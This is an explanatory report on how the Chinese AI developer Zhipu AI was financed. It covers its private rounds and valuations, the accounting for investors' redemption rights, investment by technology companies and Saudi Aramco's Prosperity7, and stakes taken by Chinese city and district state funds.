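# How Zhipu AI was funded: technology companies, Saudi Aramco's Prosperity7 and Chinese state funds

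## Zhipu's financing rounds and how its valuation grew

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. A team from Tsinghua University founded it in June 2019. Tang Jie, a co-founder, is a Tsinghua professor and directs the Foundation Model Research Center at the university's AI institute, according to the technology news outlet DIGITIMES. The company began work on its own family of models, GLM (General Language Model), in 2020. It earns most of its revenue by installing models on its customers' own machines. It does business abroad as Z.ai. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, the name used in its stock exchange filings from early that year.

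Zhipu started with registered capital of RMB10 million (about seven yuan, or RMB, to the US dollar). Beijing Lianpai, a partnership controlled by the chairman, Liu Debing, held about 49% and Tang about 22%. Two outside investors, CAS Star and Huakong Technology Transfer, held nearly 23% between them. From 2021 to May 2025 the company raised a further RMB8.364 billion in eight financing rounds. These figures, and those below that have no other source, come from Zhipu's pre-listing prospectus of 30 December 2025.

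### How a private round sets a valuation

An unlisted company's shares have no market price, so its valuation is the price investors last paid for each new share, multiplied by the total number of shares. The pre-money valuation counts only the shares that existed before the round. The post-money valuation also counts the new shares, so it is normally higher by the amount of new money.

In B6, Zhipu's last private round, investors paid RMB60.52 a share. (Zhipu restated all its past share prices to reflect a ten-for-one split just before the listing; the investors originally paid about RMB605 a share.) Zhipu had about 330.5 million shares before the round, which at that price valued it at RMB20.0 billion pre-money. The investors bought 72.3 million new shares for RMB4.377 billion, bringing the total to 402.8 million shares and the post-money valuation to RMB24.377 billion. The new shares made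 up about 18% of the company (4.377 ÷ 24.377).

The RMB24.4 billion valuation assumes that all the shares were worth the price that investors agreed to pay for 18% of them. This overstates the value of the founders' shares in particular, because the founders did not have the special rights that the investors received.

### The eight rounds

| Round | Date | New money (RMB million) | Price per share (RMB) | Pre-money (RMB million) | Post-money (RMB million) |
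|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | agreed April 2021 | 20 | 3.87 | 387 | 407 |
| A | agreed April 2021 | 152 | 6.65 | 700 | 852 |
| B1 | agreed January–February 2022 | 208 | 14.24 | 1,900 | 2,108 |
| B2 | completed August 2023 | 410 | 17.42, then 18.76 | 2,580 | 3,210 |
| B3 | completed January 2024 | 609 | 22.49, then 23.09 | 3,850 | 4,572 |
| B4 | completed August 2024 | 1,229 | 28.78 | 6,000 | 7,229 |
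| B5 | completed November 2024 | 1,359 | 43.00 | 12,000 | 13,359 |
| B6 | completed May 2025 | 4,377 | 60.52 | 20,000 | 24,377 |

The investor in the Angel round contributed intellectual property appraised at RMB20.37 million instead of cash, so the eight rounds raised about RMB8.344 billion in cash. The price rose partway through the B2 and B3 rounds. Zhipu calculated its pre-money valuations for those rounds at the lower price and its post-money valuations at the higher one, so the two differ by more than the money raised.

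Zhipu's valuation rose sixtyfold from the Angel round to B6, but its share price rose less than sixteenfold because the company issued new shares, raising the total from 105 million to 403 million. For an investor who bought in 2021 and held on, the shares therefore rose in value less than sixteenfold.

Investors often agreed a price and paid long before a round formally closed, so the completion dates can mislead. B4 closed in August 2024, but its money had very likely arrived by the end of 2023. During 2023 the sums that Zhipu's balance sheet recorded as owed to investors (for reasons explained below) rose by RMB2.72 billion. Growth in older claims accounts for only RMB161 million of that, and B2 and B3 together for about RMB1.02 billion. That leaves about RMB1.5 billion, more than the whole of B4. The price of B6 was also set early. Zhipu closed the first part of the round in December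 2024, but DIGITIMES puts the valuation above RMB20 billion by September, and on 3 September one investor signed a loan agreement that tied its future shares to the round's price.

### Why the price rose

In the prospectus Zhipu gives its own reasons for each step:

- **Angel to A:** Its early products, built on knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things), had begun to earn steady revenue, and its researchers had started to train a large language model.
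- **A to B1:** In September 2021 it released GLM-10B, its first model with ten billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training.
- **B1 to B2:** In August 2022 it released the much larger GLM-130B for anyone to download, and a month later the coding model CodeGeeX.
- **B2 to B3, and B3 to B4:** In March 2023 it released the chat model ChatGLM with a small open version, and their influence on the market kept growing.
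- **B4 to B5:** Its chatbot Zhipu QingYan was among the first in China to complete the regulatory filing for large models.
- **B5 to B6:** It released GLM-4 and the image-reading GLM-4V.

The reason given for the 72% price increase from the Angel round to the A round is hard to believe, because the agreements for both rounds date from April 2021. The Angel price was based on an appraisal of intellectual property, while the A price was based on what venture investors would pay in cash. That difference probably explains more of the increase than anything the company did between the rounds. The reasons given for later increases fit the timing better, but a release that came before a price rise did not necessarily cause it.

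Zhipu mentions investor sentiment only in a footnote, as one of the factors behind its valuations. The excitement after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious source of that sentiment, but it cannot explain all of the growth. The share price had already more than doubled between the A and B1 rounds, and B1 took place in early 2022, "nearly a year before ChatGPT", according to *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026) by Qiming Venture Partners, which co-led the round. Over the next three rounds, the price doubled again, from RMB14.24 to RMB28.78. The amount raised grew far more, with B2, B3 and B4 bringing in RMB2.25 billion, compared with RMB380 million in all the earlier rounds. Zhipu released ChatGLM four months after ChatGPT, into a market that ChatGPT had created, so it is impossible to separate how much each model contributed to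 this growth.

Zhipu's reasons for its rising valuation also have little to do with earnings. Revenue grew from RMB57 million in 2022 to RMB312 million in 2024, but the annual loss grew from RMB144 million to RMB2.96 billion, mostly because of research and development. The post-money valuation in the B6 round was 78 times 2024 revenue. Investors were paying for future models, and Zhipu needed them to keep investing because it used up an average of RMB327 million a month in the first half of 2025. At that rate, all the money raised in B6 would last about 13 months.

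On 16 January 2025, midway through the B6 round, the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Investors who bought in May paid the same price as before, RMB60.52 a share. They may have thought the listing harmless, as Zhipu maintained that it did not rely on restricted items, or they may have been bound by terms agreed earlier.

### Special rights and negative equity

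Zhipu's investors received special rights with their shares, as venture investors usually do. A liquidation preference entitled them to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company failed. They also had anti-dilution protection, which typically compensates an investor if the company later sells shares at a lower price. Investors could also hold a right to nominate directors, and the venture firm Legend Capital used its right to put one on the board. Other clauses gave them access to information, first refusal on new shares and on shares that others wanted to sell, and the right to join in when another shareholder sold.

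The right with the largest effect on the accounts was redemption, which lets an investor make the company buy back the investor's shares, for example if the company does not list on a stock market. Such shares resemble a loan, so under the international accounting standards that Zhipu follows, the company records a liability equal to the present value of what it might have to pay.

If an investor pays RMB100 million for redeemable shares, the company's cash and liabilities both rise by that amount, so its equity (assets minus liabilities) doesn't change. When the company spends the money on research, its equity falls because the liability remains. The liability also grows a little each year as the possible buy-back gets closer. The more a loss-making company raises and spends this way, the more negative its equity becomes.

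Zhipu's accounts show this pattern. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by RMB180 million at the end of 2022, RMB983 million at the end of 2023, RMB3.96 billion at the end of 2024 and RMB6.15 billion in June 2025. ET Net's *Company Information*, a page of company accounts, lists assets of RMB4.85 billion and liabilities of RMB12.96 billion at the end of 2025, so equity was about minus RMB8.1 billion just before the listing. Growth in the investors' claims also added RMB1.1 billion to the losses Zhipu reported from 2022 to June 2025, although no cash left the company.

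This did not make Zhipu insolvent in the ordinary sense. Investors acquired or accumulated claims of RMB9.1 billion between the end of 2022 and June 2025. Counting those claims as equity turns Zhipu's net liabilities of RMB6.15 billion into net assets of roughly RMB3 billion. But if the listing had failed and the investors had all asked for their money back, Zhipu could not have paid them from the RMB2.55 billion of cash it held in June 2025.

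The investors' special rights ended in two steps. Under an agreement of 27 June 2025, the investors gave up their redemption right immediately before Zhipu first applied to list, on 30 June. That right would revive if Zhipu withdrew the application, if the exchange or a regulator rejected it, or if twelve months passed without a listing. The other special rights were to lapse automatically just before trading began, on 8 January 2026. The investors' claims could not move from liabilities to equity until then, so the accounts for the end of 2025 still count them as liabilities.

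### Reported totals and filed ones

Press reports put Zhipu's funding considerably higher than the RMB8.364 billion in its prospectus. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) gives a total of more than RMB10 billion, which Caixin calculated itself and which excludes the Shanghai investment. DIGITIMES reports more than RMB16 billion from about 15 rounds but cites no source for the total.

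Part of the gap comes from money that investors had announced but not paid. Caixin Global reported RMB1 billion from Shanghai, but the prospectus records a single payment of RMB500 million from a Shanghai fund. The Shanghai investors had probably announced a total and paid half of it. If other backers did the same, a total based on announcements would exceed the amount paid. The Shanghai investment alone does not explain the gap, because Caixin's figure is still at least RMB2.1 billion higher than the filed one when the Shanghai money is excluded from both.

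When an early investor sells shares to a later one, Zhipu receives no money, but a news report may still count the sale as funding. Such sales could account for at most a few hundred million yuan of Caixin's July figure, if the shares are valued at the prices of their rounds. The prospectus also records at least RMB386 million of sales in August 2025, too late to be included in that figure.

The total from DIGITIMES is nearly twice the filed one, and double counting is a plausible cause. Several of the eight rounds closed in stages, and counting each stage separately gives 16, close to the outlet's 15. A tally built from news items could easily count a stage both by itself and as part of its round. In late 2024 and early 2025, four investors also lent Zhipu RMB830 million through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at an agreed price. The notes became B6 shares only on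 29 May 2025, so the same money could have been reported first as a loan and later as shares.

Reported valuations match the filed ones much more closely. The "more than 20 billion yuan" that both outlets reported is Zhipu's pre-money valuation in the B6 round, which excludes the RMB4.4 billion raised in that round.

The RMB40 billion valuation sometimes given for July 2025, twice B6's pre-money figure, is hard to reconcile with the share sales of August 2025. It implies about RMB99 a share, but apart from one holder who passed on its shares at their 2021 cost, the sellers accepted about RMB46.60 to RMB49.65. Those prices were 18% to 23% below B6's and valued the company at RMB18.8 billion to RMB20.0 billion. Existing shares often sell at a discount, and the buyers knew that Chinese law would bar them from selling for twelve months after a listing, but a discount of about half is hard to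 explain that way. The share price passed RMB99 five months after these sales, when Zhipu listed at HK$116.20, or about RMB105.

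## Investment by technology companies, venture funds and Saudi Aramco's Prosperity7

On 20 October 2023 Zhipu announced that it had raised more than RMB2.5 billion, about $342 million, since the start of the year. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Join $340 Million Funding for AI Startup Zhipu* (2023) lists among the investors Alibaba and Tencent, China's two largest technology companies, the food delivery company Meituan, the payments company Ant Group, the phone maker Xiaomi and HongShan, the venture firm formerly called Sequoia China. Pandaily's *Zhipu Huazhang Raises 2.5 Billion Yuan in Financing* also lists the software company Kingsoft, the recruitment app Boss Zhipin, the tutoring company TAL Education, the investment firms Shunwei and Hillhouse, and a fund that invests social security money.

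The announced sum is close to what the prospectus records, but no set of rounds adds up to it. Rounds B1 to B4 raised RMB2.456 billion, but B1's investors had signed by February 2022, and without B1 the total is RMB2.248 billion. Zhipu's accounts are a better match. They indicate that investors put in about RMB2.56 billion of new money during 2023, roughly RMB310 million more than B2, B3 and B4 together. Early payments for B5 could explain the extra, and B1 could explain part of it, since Zhipu did not complete that round until February 2023. The announced sum was therefore about right for the year as a whole, though some of the money may not yet have been paid in October, because part of B3 closed only in January 2024.

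### The companies behind the unfamiliar names

Few of the announced investors are named among the buyers in the prospectus, because large investors usually hold shares through an investment vehicle, a company or partnership often with an unfamiliar name. The table matches the technology companies to their vehicles and counts only money paid to Zhipu, not purchases from other shareholders.

| Investor | Investment vehicle | Rounds | Paid to Zhipu (RMB million) | Stake before the listing |
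|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Tianjin Sankuai | B2 | 300 | 4.27% |
| Ant Group | Shanghai Yunya and Shanghai Feiya | B3, B4, B5 | 600 | 3.99% |
| Tencent | Guangxi Tencent Venture Capital | B4 | 200 | 1.73% |
| Alibaba (almost certainly) | Duoxiang Network | B4 | 50 | 1.68% |
| Lei Jun's companies | Beijing Shunying | B4 | 150 | 1.29% |
| TAL Education | a Beijing subsidiary | B4 | 100 | 0.86% |
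| Kanzhun, owner of Boss Zhipin | Xiaofeng Technology | B4, B5 | 130 | 0.37% |

These seven investors paid Zhipu RMB1.53 billion, about 18% of the total it raised in its eight private rounds. They paid RMB1.1 billion of this in 2023, just under half of the money raised in rounds B2, B3 and B4. None of them bought shares in B6, the largest round. The only technology company that clearly invested in B6 was the computer maker Lenovo, whose venture arm lent Zhipu RMB100 million in early 2025 and took B6 shares in repayment.

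Meituan made the largest single payment of the 2023 rounds and was the only buyer at the lower B2 price of RMB17.42 a share. It bought no more shares after that, so its stake shrank from 8.26% in June 2024 to 4.27% a year later as Zhipu issued shares to others. Ant kept buying and made two-thirds of its investment in Zhipu in B5.

There is strong evidence that Duoxiang Network is Alibaba's vehicle, although the prospectus does not name Alibaba as its owner. Two partnerships each own half of Duoxiang's parent company, and the company that manages both has four equal owners, Zheng Junfang, Wu Zeming, Jiang Fang and Shao Xiaofeng. All four have held senior posts at Alibaba, and Jiang is one of its co-founders. Duoxiang also bought shares alongside Ant, which Alibaba founded and still owns about a third of. In October 2023 Ant's vehicle bought shares from CAS Star, one of Zhipu's first outside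 investors, and transferred exactly half of them to Duoxiang. In December it transferred exactly half of the shares it had bought in the B3 round to Duoxiang. Duoxiang and Ant's vehicle then paid RMB50 million each in the B4 round, which Alibaba had joined with Tencent, according to TechNode's *Alibaba and Tencent jointly invest in state-backed AI startup ZhipuAI* (2023).

Alibaba therefore paid Zhipu only about $7 million directly, although its name featured prominently in the headlines. If Ant resold its B3 shares at cost, Alibaba in effect supplied another RMB75 million of that round, and Ant supplied that much less.

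Pandaily lists Xiaomi, Kingsoft and Shunwei as three separate investors, but only one vehicle, Beijing Shunying, fits them. Lei Jun founded Xiaomi, chairs Kingsoft and co-founded Shunwei. He is also one of four people who ultimately own Beijing Shunying's general partner, which manages the partnership's money. Limited partners supply that money, and two of them, Shunmi Shunying and Shunjin Shunying, each hold a third of the partnership. Their names seem to combine the "Shun" of Shunwei with parts of the Chinese names of Xiaomi ("mi") and Kingsoft ("jin"). If so, Xiaomi probably contributed about RMB50 million, through a fund it did not manage. The names are the only evidence for this, and the prospectus does not list Xiaomi as a shareholder.

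HongShan's vehicle is harder to identify. Zhipu described the owners of only those investors that held at least 1% of its shares, and HongShan presumably held less. After the other announced investors are matched to buyers in the B4 round, two vehicles remain, Xiamen Yaheng and Ningbo Mingheng, along with two investors, HongShan and Hillhouse. Each vehicle paid RMB100 million in that round, and they held 0.95% and 0.86% of Zhipu before the listing. HongShan may well have invested through one of them, but it could also have put money into a fund run by someone else.

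### Venture firms

Legend Capital was the largest outside shareholder, although the technology companies got most of the attention in 2023. It invested RMB125 million in B1, before the ChatGPT boom, and kept investing through B6. Its three funds together held 6.73% before the listing, although one of them invests almost entirely social security money. Qiming Venture Partners, which also first invested in B1, paid Zhipu RMB154 million over three rounds and held 2.49%.

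Capital Today, Xu Xin's investment firm, put RMB255 million into B3 through Trend Mega, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. That was more than Tencent paid, and the shares it bought amounted to about 2.8% of Zhipu before the listing. Two funds under another investor, Ye Xiaobin, together held about 4.1%, close to Meituan's stake. Pandaily's list omits Capital Today, Ye's funds and Qiming, so anyone judging from the announcement would have overestimated how much of Zhipu the famous companies owned. In late 2025, after years of selling shares, the founders and the partnerships that hold employees' shares still had 33%, more than twice the 14% that the seven investors in the table held together.

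Besides providing money, Zhipu's better-known backers helped it qualify to list in Hong Kong. It listed under the rules for specialist technology companies, which require support from experienced investors who are independent of the company. Legend and Meituan were the main investors meeting this requirement. Each had held more than 3% of Zhipu for at least a year before it applied, and together they held more than 10%.

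### What the technology companies stood to gain

A company that rents out computing power has an obvious reason to back a model developer. The developer will spend much of its money on computing, so the investor can hope to get some of its investment back as revenue. This motive is plausible for Alibaba and Tencent, but less so for Meituan, which invested more than either and is mainly a delivery business. A Financial Times article reprinted in Wildcats and Black Sheep's *Saudi Fund Invests In China Effort To Create Rival To OpenAI* described Zhipu and its closest rivals as dependent on government funds and large Chinese cloud providers, and named Alibaba Cloud as the Alibaba business that had invested.

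Access to Zhipu's models is a weaker explanation for these investments, because anyone could download some of the models and Zhipu sold the others to any business. Owning shares might have helped Kanzhun or TAL get a model adapted to recruitment or teaching, but they could have bought that service as ordinary customers.

The evidence for hedging is much better. Many of Zhipu's 2023 investors also joined a $300 million round for its rival Baichuan, according to Bloomberg. Fortune's *Alibaba leads financing round Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2024) reported that Alibaba then led a $1 billion round for another rival, Moonshot AI, and a round for MiniMax, whose earlier backers included Tencent and Hillhouse. Alibaba and Tencent also had their own generative AI products, as Silicon UK noted. No one in 2023 knew which Chinese developer would do best, and a company with Tencent's resources could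 easily afford RMB200 million to avoid missing out on one of them. Alibaba's hedge was lopsided, since the Moonshot round it led was worth more than 100 times what it paid Zhipu directly.

Some investors may simply have wanted a profit. Kanzhun paid RMB130 million for its shares in B4 and B5. In August 2025 it sold almost two-thirds of them to other investors for the same amount and kept the rest.

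### How much Prosperity7 invested

Prosperity7 is a $3 billion venture fund within the investment arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. On 31 May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* reported that the fund had joined Zhipu's latest round, which valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. The Financial Times gave the same figures and called Prosperity7 a minority investor. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither said how much Prosperity7 invested.

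The prospectus records one payment from Prosperity7, of RMB213.03 million, in round B5. The uneven sum suggests a commitment of exactly $30 million, converted at RMB7.10 to the dollar. It was the largest single payment in the round, although Ant paid more in two instalments. It bought 1.23% of the company, as measured just before the listing. The round itself was much smaller than the press reports suggested:

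| | Reported in May 2024 | Round B5 in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about $400 million | RMB1.359 billion (about $190 million) |
| Valuation | about $3 billion | RMB13.4 billion post-money (about $1.9 billion) |

A wrong share price in the press reports could not by itself explain the gap. An investment of $400 million buys 13.3% of a company at a post-money valuation of $3 billion, or 11.8% if the $3 billion is a pre-money valuation, but B5's new shares came to only 10.2% of Zhipu. Company registration data confirm the size of the round independently of the prospectus. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing Shenzhen government funds shareholders* reports that Zhipu's registered capital rose from RMB27.91 million to RMB31.07 million, which matches B5 exactly.

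B4 and B5 together raised about $364 million, which a source might well have rounded up to $400 million. But B4's investors valued Zhipu at only about $1 billion, so combining the rounds makes the reported valuation even harder to explain.

The valuation better fits the next round, B6, which had a pre-money valuation of RMB20 billion (about $2.8 billion). Zhipu was already preparing B6 by early September 2024. The sources in May were probably describing what Zhipu hoped to raise next, or a fundraising drive that later became parts of B5 and B6, and Prosperity7 probably paid a price agreed earlier.

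An earlier press valuation had also been close to that of the next funding round. In September 2023 TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, put B4's valuation at $1 billion, close to the RMB7.2 billion in the prospectus. A month later TechNode's *ZhipuAI raises $342 million this year led by Chinese tech majors* (2023) gave a valuation of more than RMB10 billion. No completed round had that valuation, but it was not far below B5's pre-money valuation of RMB12 billion.

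Prosperity7's payment of $30 million is a round number in dollars, which suggests that it paid the full amount it had agreed. It may have promised more and paid only part, but nothing in the press reports or the prospectus points to a larger promise.

### Why a small stake drew attention

The $30 million was about 1% of Prosperity7's fund. The deal made news because no foreign firm was previously known to have backed a major Chinese developer of generative AI, according to Bloomberg. Capital Today's offshore company had bought Zhipu shares in 2023, but a Chinese investor controls that company. The Financial Times reported that SoftBank and Tiger Global, which had financed an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies, did not invest in this one. In 2023 the US government had announced a ban on some American investment in Chinese AI. A consultant in Beijing told the newspaper that Saudi money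 had become so important to Chinese technology companies "because the US funds aren't here".

The United States was also pressing Gulf investors to choose between it and China. Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story, links the deal to growing American scrutiny of Middle Eastern funds with ties to China. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and removed Chinese hardware from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The head of Alat, a Saudi state technology company, said in May 2024 that he would divest from China if the United States forced him to. But a person close to Prosperity7 told the Financial Times, "The Saudis don't want Silicon Valley dominating this industry."

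Prosperity7 invested in both Chinese and American companies. In 2022 it backed the Chinese robot maker Jaka and the AI drug developer Insilico Medicine, according to AVCJ's *Prosperity7 Ventures*. The investor database Fundable's *Prosperity7 Ventures* lists American holdings including Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI, the chip designer SiFive and the business software company Uniphore. These gave Prosperity7 something to lose if the US government objected to its Chinese holdings. Even so, at the end of 2025, almost a year after the US government had put Zhipu on its Entity List, Prosperity7 still held every Zhipu share it had bought.

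Chinese law also generally caps foreign ownership at 50% in value-added telecommunications, a category that covers many online services, including public chatbots. The cap rules out a foreign takeover of a company like Zhipu, but it did not constrain this investment, because Prosperity7, Capital Today's offshore company and the Ant vehicle owned by a Cayman Islands company held less than 7% between them. The listed parent companies of Tencent and Alibaba are registered in the Cayman Islands and therefore count as foreign, so the cap probably explains why founders and executives own the two groups' vehicles instead.

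A Saudi backer might bring Zhipu customers as well as cash. Chinese companies traditionally pay poorly for business software, the Financial Times noted, and foreign investors can help a developer sell abroad. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie spoke at a Prosperity7 forum in Beijing the same month the investment became public. By 2025 Zhipu was supplying AI systems to governments and state-owned companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to an OpenAI post described in The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*. OpenAI competes with Zhipu and was warning about its rise. There is no evidence that Prosperity7 arranged the sales.

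The investment did not give Zhipu exclusive access to Saudi business. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, has commissioned an Arabic-language model from Zhipu's rival MiniMax, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia*.

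## Investment by Chinese state funds, 2023 to 2025

Prosperity7's RMB213 million was small compared with what Chinese cities and districts paid. In December 2024, a fund backed mainly by one district of Tianjin bought RMB950 million of new shares. No other investor paid Zhipu as much at once, and Legend Capital's three funds paid less in total over six rounds. By mid-2025, funds from Beijing, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai had also invested. Payment figures come from the prospectus unless another source is cited.

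### How a Chinese city buys shares

City governments in China own many companies, and in each city a state assets commission exercises the government's rights as owner. When a city wants to invest in a company like Zhipu, one of these city-owned companies usually puts money into an investment fund as a limited partner. The general partner, which manages the fund, often supplies less than 1% of the capital and may be either city-owned or private.

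Zhuhai, a coastal city next to Macau, invested through a fund named after Huafa Group, a city-owned conglomerate with roots in property development. Huafa Group supplied 62.5% of the fund's capital, and a technology company whose largest shareholder is Huafa Group supplied another 37.37%. The general partner, which belongs to a different city-owned company, supplied the remaining 0.13%. Zhuhai's state assets commission ultimately controls both Huafa Group and the general partner.

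On 26 January 2025 the fund agreed to lend Zhipu RMB100 million through a convertible note, and on 17 March it agreed to lend RMB400 million more on nearly the same terms. The loans were to convert into shares at the B6 price once Zhipu had changed from a limited liability company into a joint stock company, which it did on 26 March. The two sides signed an agreement to carry out the conversion on 13 May, and on 29 May the fund received 826,211 shares (8.26 million after the ten-for-one split) for its RMB500 million. These shares made up 2.05% of Zhipu before the listing.

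Zhipu probably borrowed because it was changing its legal form. It had to become a joint stock company to list, and it based the conversion on its audited net assets at 31 January 2025, giving each existing owner shares in proportion to its stake. A new shareholder in February would have complicated this, whereas a loan provided the money immediately without changing who owned the company. The loan also gave Zhuhai some protection, since Zhipu would still have owed it the money if the conversion had failed.

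### The state investors before 2025

State-linked bodies had been involved since the A round of April 2021. One investor in that round, Dachen Chuanghong, has a general partner controlled by a committee of Hunan province, though the fund's money comes from 49 limited partners, none of which supplied more than 30%. The city of Kunshan became a small indirect investor in 2022, because it had supplied 30% of the capital of one of Qiming's two funds.

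The table lists the state-majority funds, meaning those that get more than half of their capital from state bodies, regardless of who manages them. Most are also local state funds, which get almost all of their capital from a city or district.

| Fund | State body behind it | Manager | Round | Paid to Zhipu (RMB million) | Stake before the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Zhongguancun | National Social Security Fund | Legend Capital | B4, B5, B6 | 229 | 1.66% |
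| Beijing AI fund | Beijing city | a city company and Qiming | B5, B6 | 400 | 1.98% |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen city | Legend Capital | B5 | 50 | 0.44% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | district company | B6 | 500 | 2.05% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | district company | B6 | 300 | 1.23% |
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | private | B6 | 950 | 3.90% |
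| Hangzhou Chengtou | Hangzhou city | city company | B6 | 350 | 1.44% |
| Shangcheng Linghang | Shangcheng district, Hangzhou (judging by its name) | not disclosed | B6 | 100 | 0.41% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | zone company | B6 | 300 | 1.23% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai city | city company | B6 | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | private | B6 | 500 | 2.05% |

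The social security vehicle was the first of these funds to invest, putting RMB95 million into B4, very likely during 2023. The council that runs China's national pension reserve supplied 98% of the vehicle's capital, but Legend manages it. In each part of B6 that the vehicle joined, its payment and that of Legend's main fund added up to a round sum, RMB75 million in the first and RMB175 million in the second, so Legend had evidently chosen a total and divided it between the two funds. Nothing in this pattern suggests that the state picked Zhipu.

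The Beijing AI fund's investment was a more deliberate choice by a government. A guidance fund controlled by the city supplied 99% of the AI fund's capital. The AI fund has two general partners, one owned by the city and one controlled by Qiming, which already held Zhipu shares. It paid RMB200 million in the same part of B5 as Prosperity7. Two smaller buyers in B5 look like state investors from their names: a Shenzhen fund apparently tied to the state conglomerate China Merchants (RMB60 million) and a telecommunications fund from Hubei province (RMB90 million). Each held less than 1% before the listing, so Zhipu did not have to describe their owners.

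Two Beijing districts invested much larger sums in December 2024. Haidian, where Tsinghua University is located, invested RMB500 million through the Zhongguancun Science City fund, and Daxing invested RMB300 million. Each district's assets commission controls both the general partner and the only limited partner of the district's fund.

The Haihe fund is harder to classify. Two companies controlled by Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, supplied 66% of its capital. Three other limited partners, which the prospectus does not name, supplied nearly all the rest, and an individual, Wei Lidong, controls the general partner. Counting only funds managed by the state would leave out both this fund and Shanghai's, which together invested RMB1.45 billion.

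The three December payments made up RMB1.75 billion of the RMB1.92 billion that Zhipu raised that month. Zhipu again announced a higher sum. TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025) puts the funding of 17 December at RMB3 billion. The December total and B5, which had closed a month earlier, add up to RMB3.28 billion, so the announcement may have combined them.

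### Announced and recorded sums in 2025

In 2025, five cities announced investments in Zhipu within about five months. The headline figures totaled at least RMB3 billion, but the cities' funds paid RMB1.95 billion.

| City | Announced (RMB million) | Paid by the city's funds (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | over 1,000, including other investors | 450 |
| Zhuhai | 500 | 500 |
| Chengdu | 300 | 300 |
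| Beijing (second investment) | 200 | 200 |
| Shanghai | 1,000 | 500 |

Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing invested the amounts they had announced. The Manila Times (2025) attributes the RMB300 million from Chengdu to the municipal government, but the finance bureau of the city's high-tech zone controls every partner in the fund that invested it.

In March 2025 TechNode reported that Zhipu had raised more than RMB1 billion in a funding round whose investors included Hangzhou state firms. One of them, the city's construction investment fund, invested RMB350 million. The fund was set up in June 2023 with registered capital of RMB10 billion. Shangcheng Linghang invested another RMB100 million in Zhipu.

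After December 2024, B6 investors other than the five cities' funds put in RMB505 million. Legend's main fund and the social security vehicle supplied RMB175 million, and the other RMB330 million came from convertible notes held by Lenovo and two other lenders. Together with Hangzhou's money, this comes to RMB955 million, still short of RMB1 billion. The round must therefore have included another city's money or money that never arrived. Zhuhai's January loan of RMB100 million would bring the total to RMB1.055 billion. If the round did include that loan, the same RMB100 million was counted again in the RMB500 million announced for Zhuhai.

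Two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, held a signing ceremony on 2 July 2025 for an announced investment of RMB1 billion in Zhipu. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) includes a photograph of the ceremony. TechNode's *Zhipu secures $1.4 billion strategic investment from Shanghai state funds* (2025) gives the sum as RMB1 billion, but the dollar figure in its headline is ten times too high. The prospectus records only RMB500 million, which the two investors' fund, Zhihui Linghang, had already paid by 29 May, five weeks before the ceremony. Pudong's investment centre supplied about 80% of the fund's capital and a Zhangjiang company about 20%.

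Zhipu had already applied to list by the time of the ceremony, and its listing sponsor later had to confirm that all earlier investors had paid at least 120 clear days before trading began. A second share purchase at that stage would have been awkward. The other RMB500 million may have been meant for joint projects in Shanghai, or the investors may have decided not to invest it.

### What the cities wanted and what Zhipu gave

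The special investor rights listed in the prospectus do not require Zhipu to hire, build or buy in a particular place. By late 2025, Zhipu had spent about 58% of the money from its private rounds. It spent this on research, equipment and running costs, under annual budgets that the investors had approved. Approving a budget gives investors some influence over where money goes, but it does not commit Zhipu in writing to spend in a given city.

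Zhipu's subsidiaries are better evidence that the state funds expected their money to be used locally. On 25 October 2024, Zhipu set up Tianjin Knowledge Atlas with registered capital of RMB950 million, exactly what the Haihe fund paid two months later. A month earlier, it had set up Beijing Knowledge Xingyao with RMB300 million, exactly what Daxing paid. Registered capital is a sum a company's owners commit to pay in, often over several years, so the figures do not prove that Zhipu moved the money there. But two exact matches are unlikely to be chance, so Zhipu probably agreed to place each investment in a company in the investor's own district. The prospectus names these two as the only principal subsidiaries that contributed materially to Zhipu's results, so they were not empty shells.

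Zhipu also has wholly owned subsidiaries named after Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai, and one in Huangshi, a city in Hubei, the home province of the telecommunications fund. A local company can pay local taxes and employ local people, which a district government would want from such an investment. Other subsidiaries are named after Nanjing, which had no large state investor in Zhipu, and Shenzhen, whose only likely state investor was small. Zhipu evidently opened some offices for ordinary business reasons, so the existence of a subsidiary is weak evidence that Zhipu agreed to open it in return for investment.

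Besides opening subsidiaries, Zhipu took part in local computing projects and promised to help regional firms use its models. Such plans suit a city that wants its factories and offices to adopt AI, or that needs users for its computing centres. But they are statements of intent, and a company can fall short of them without penalty.

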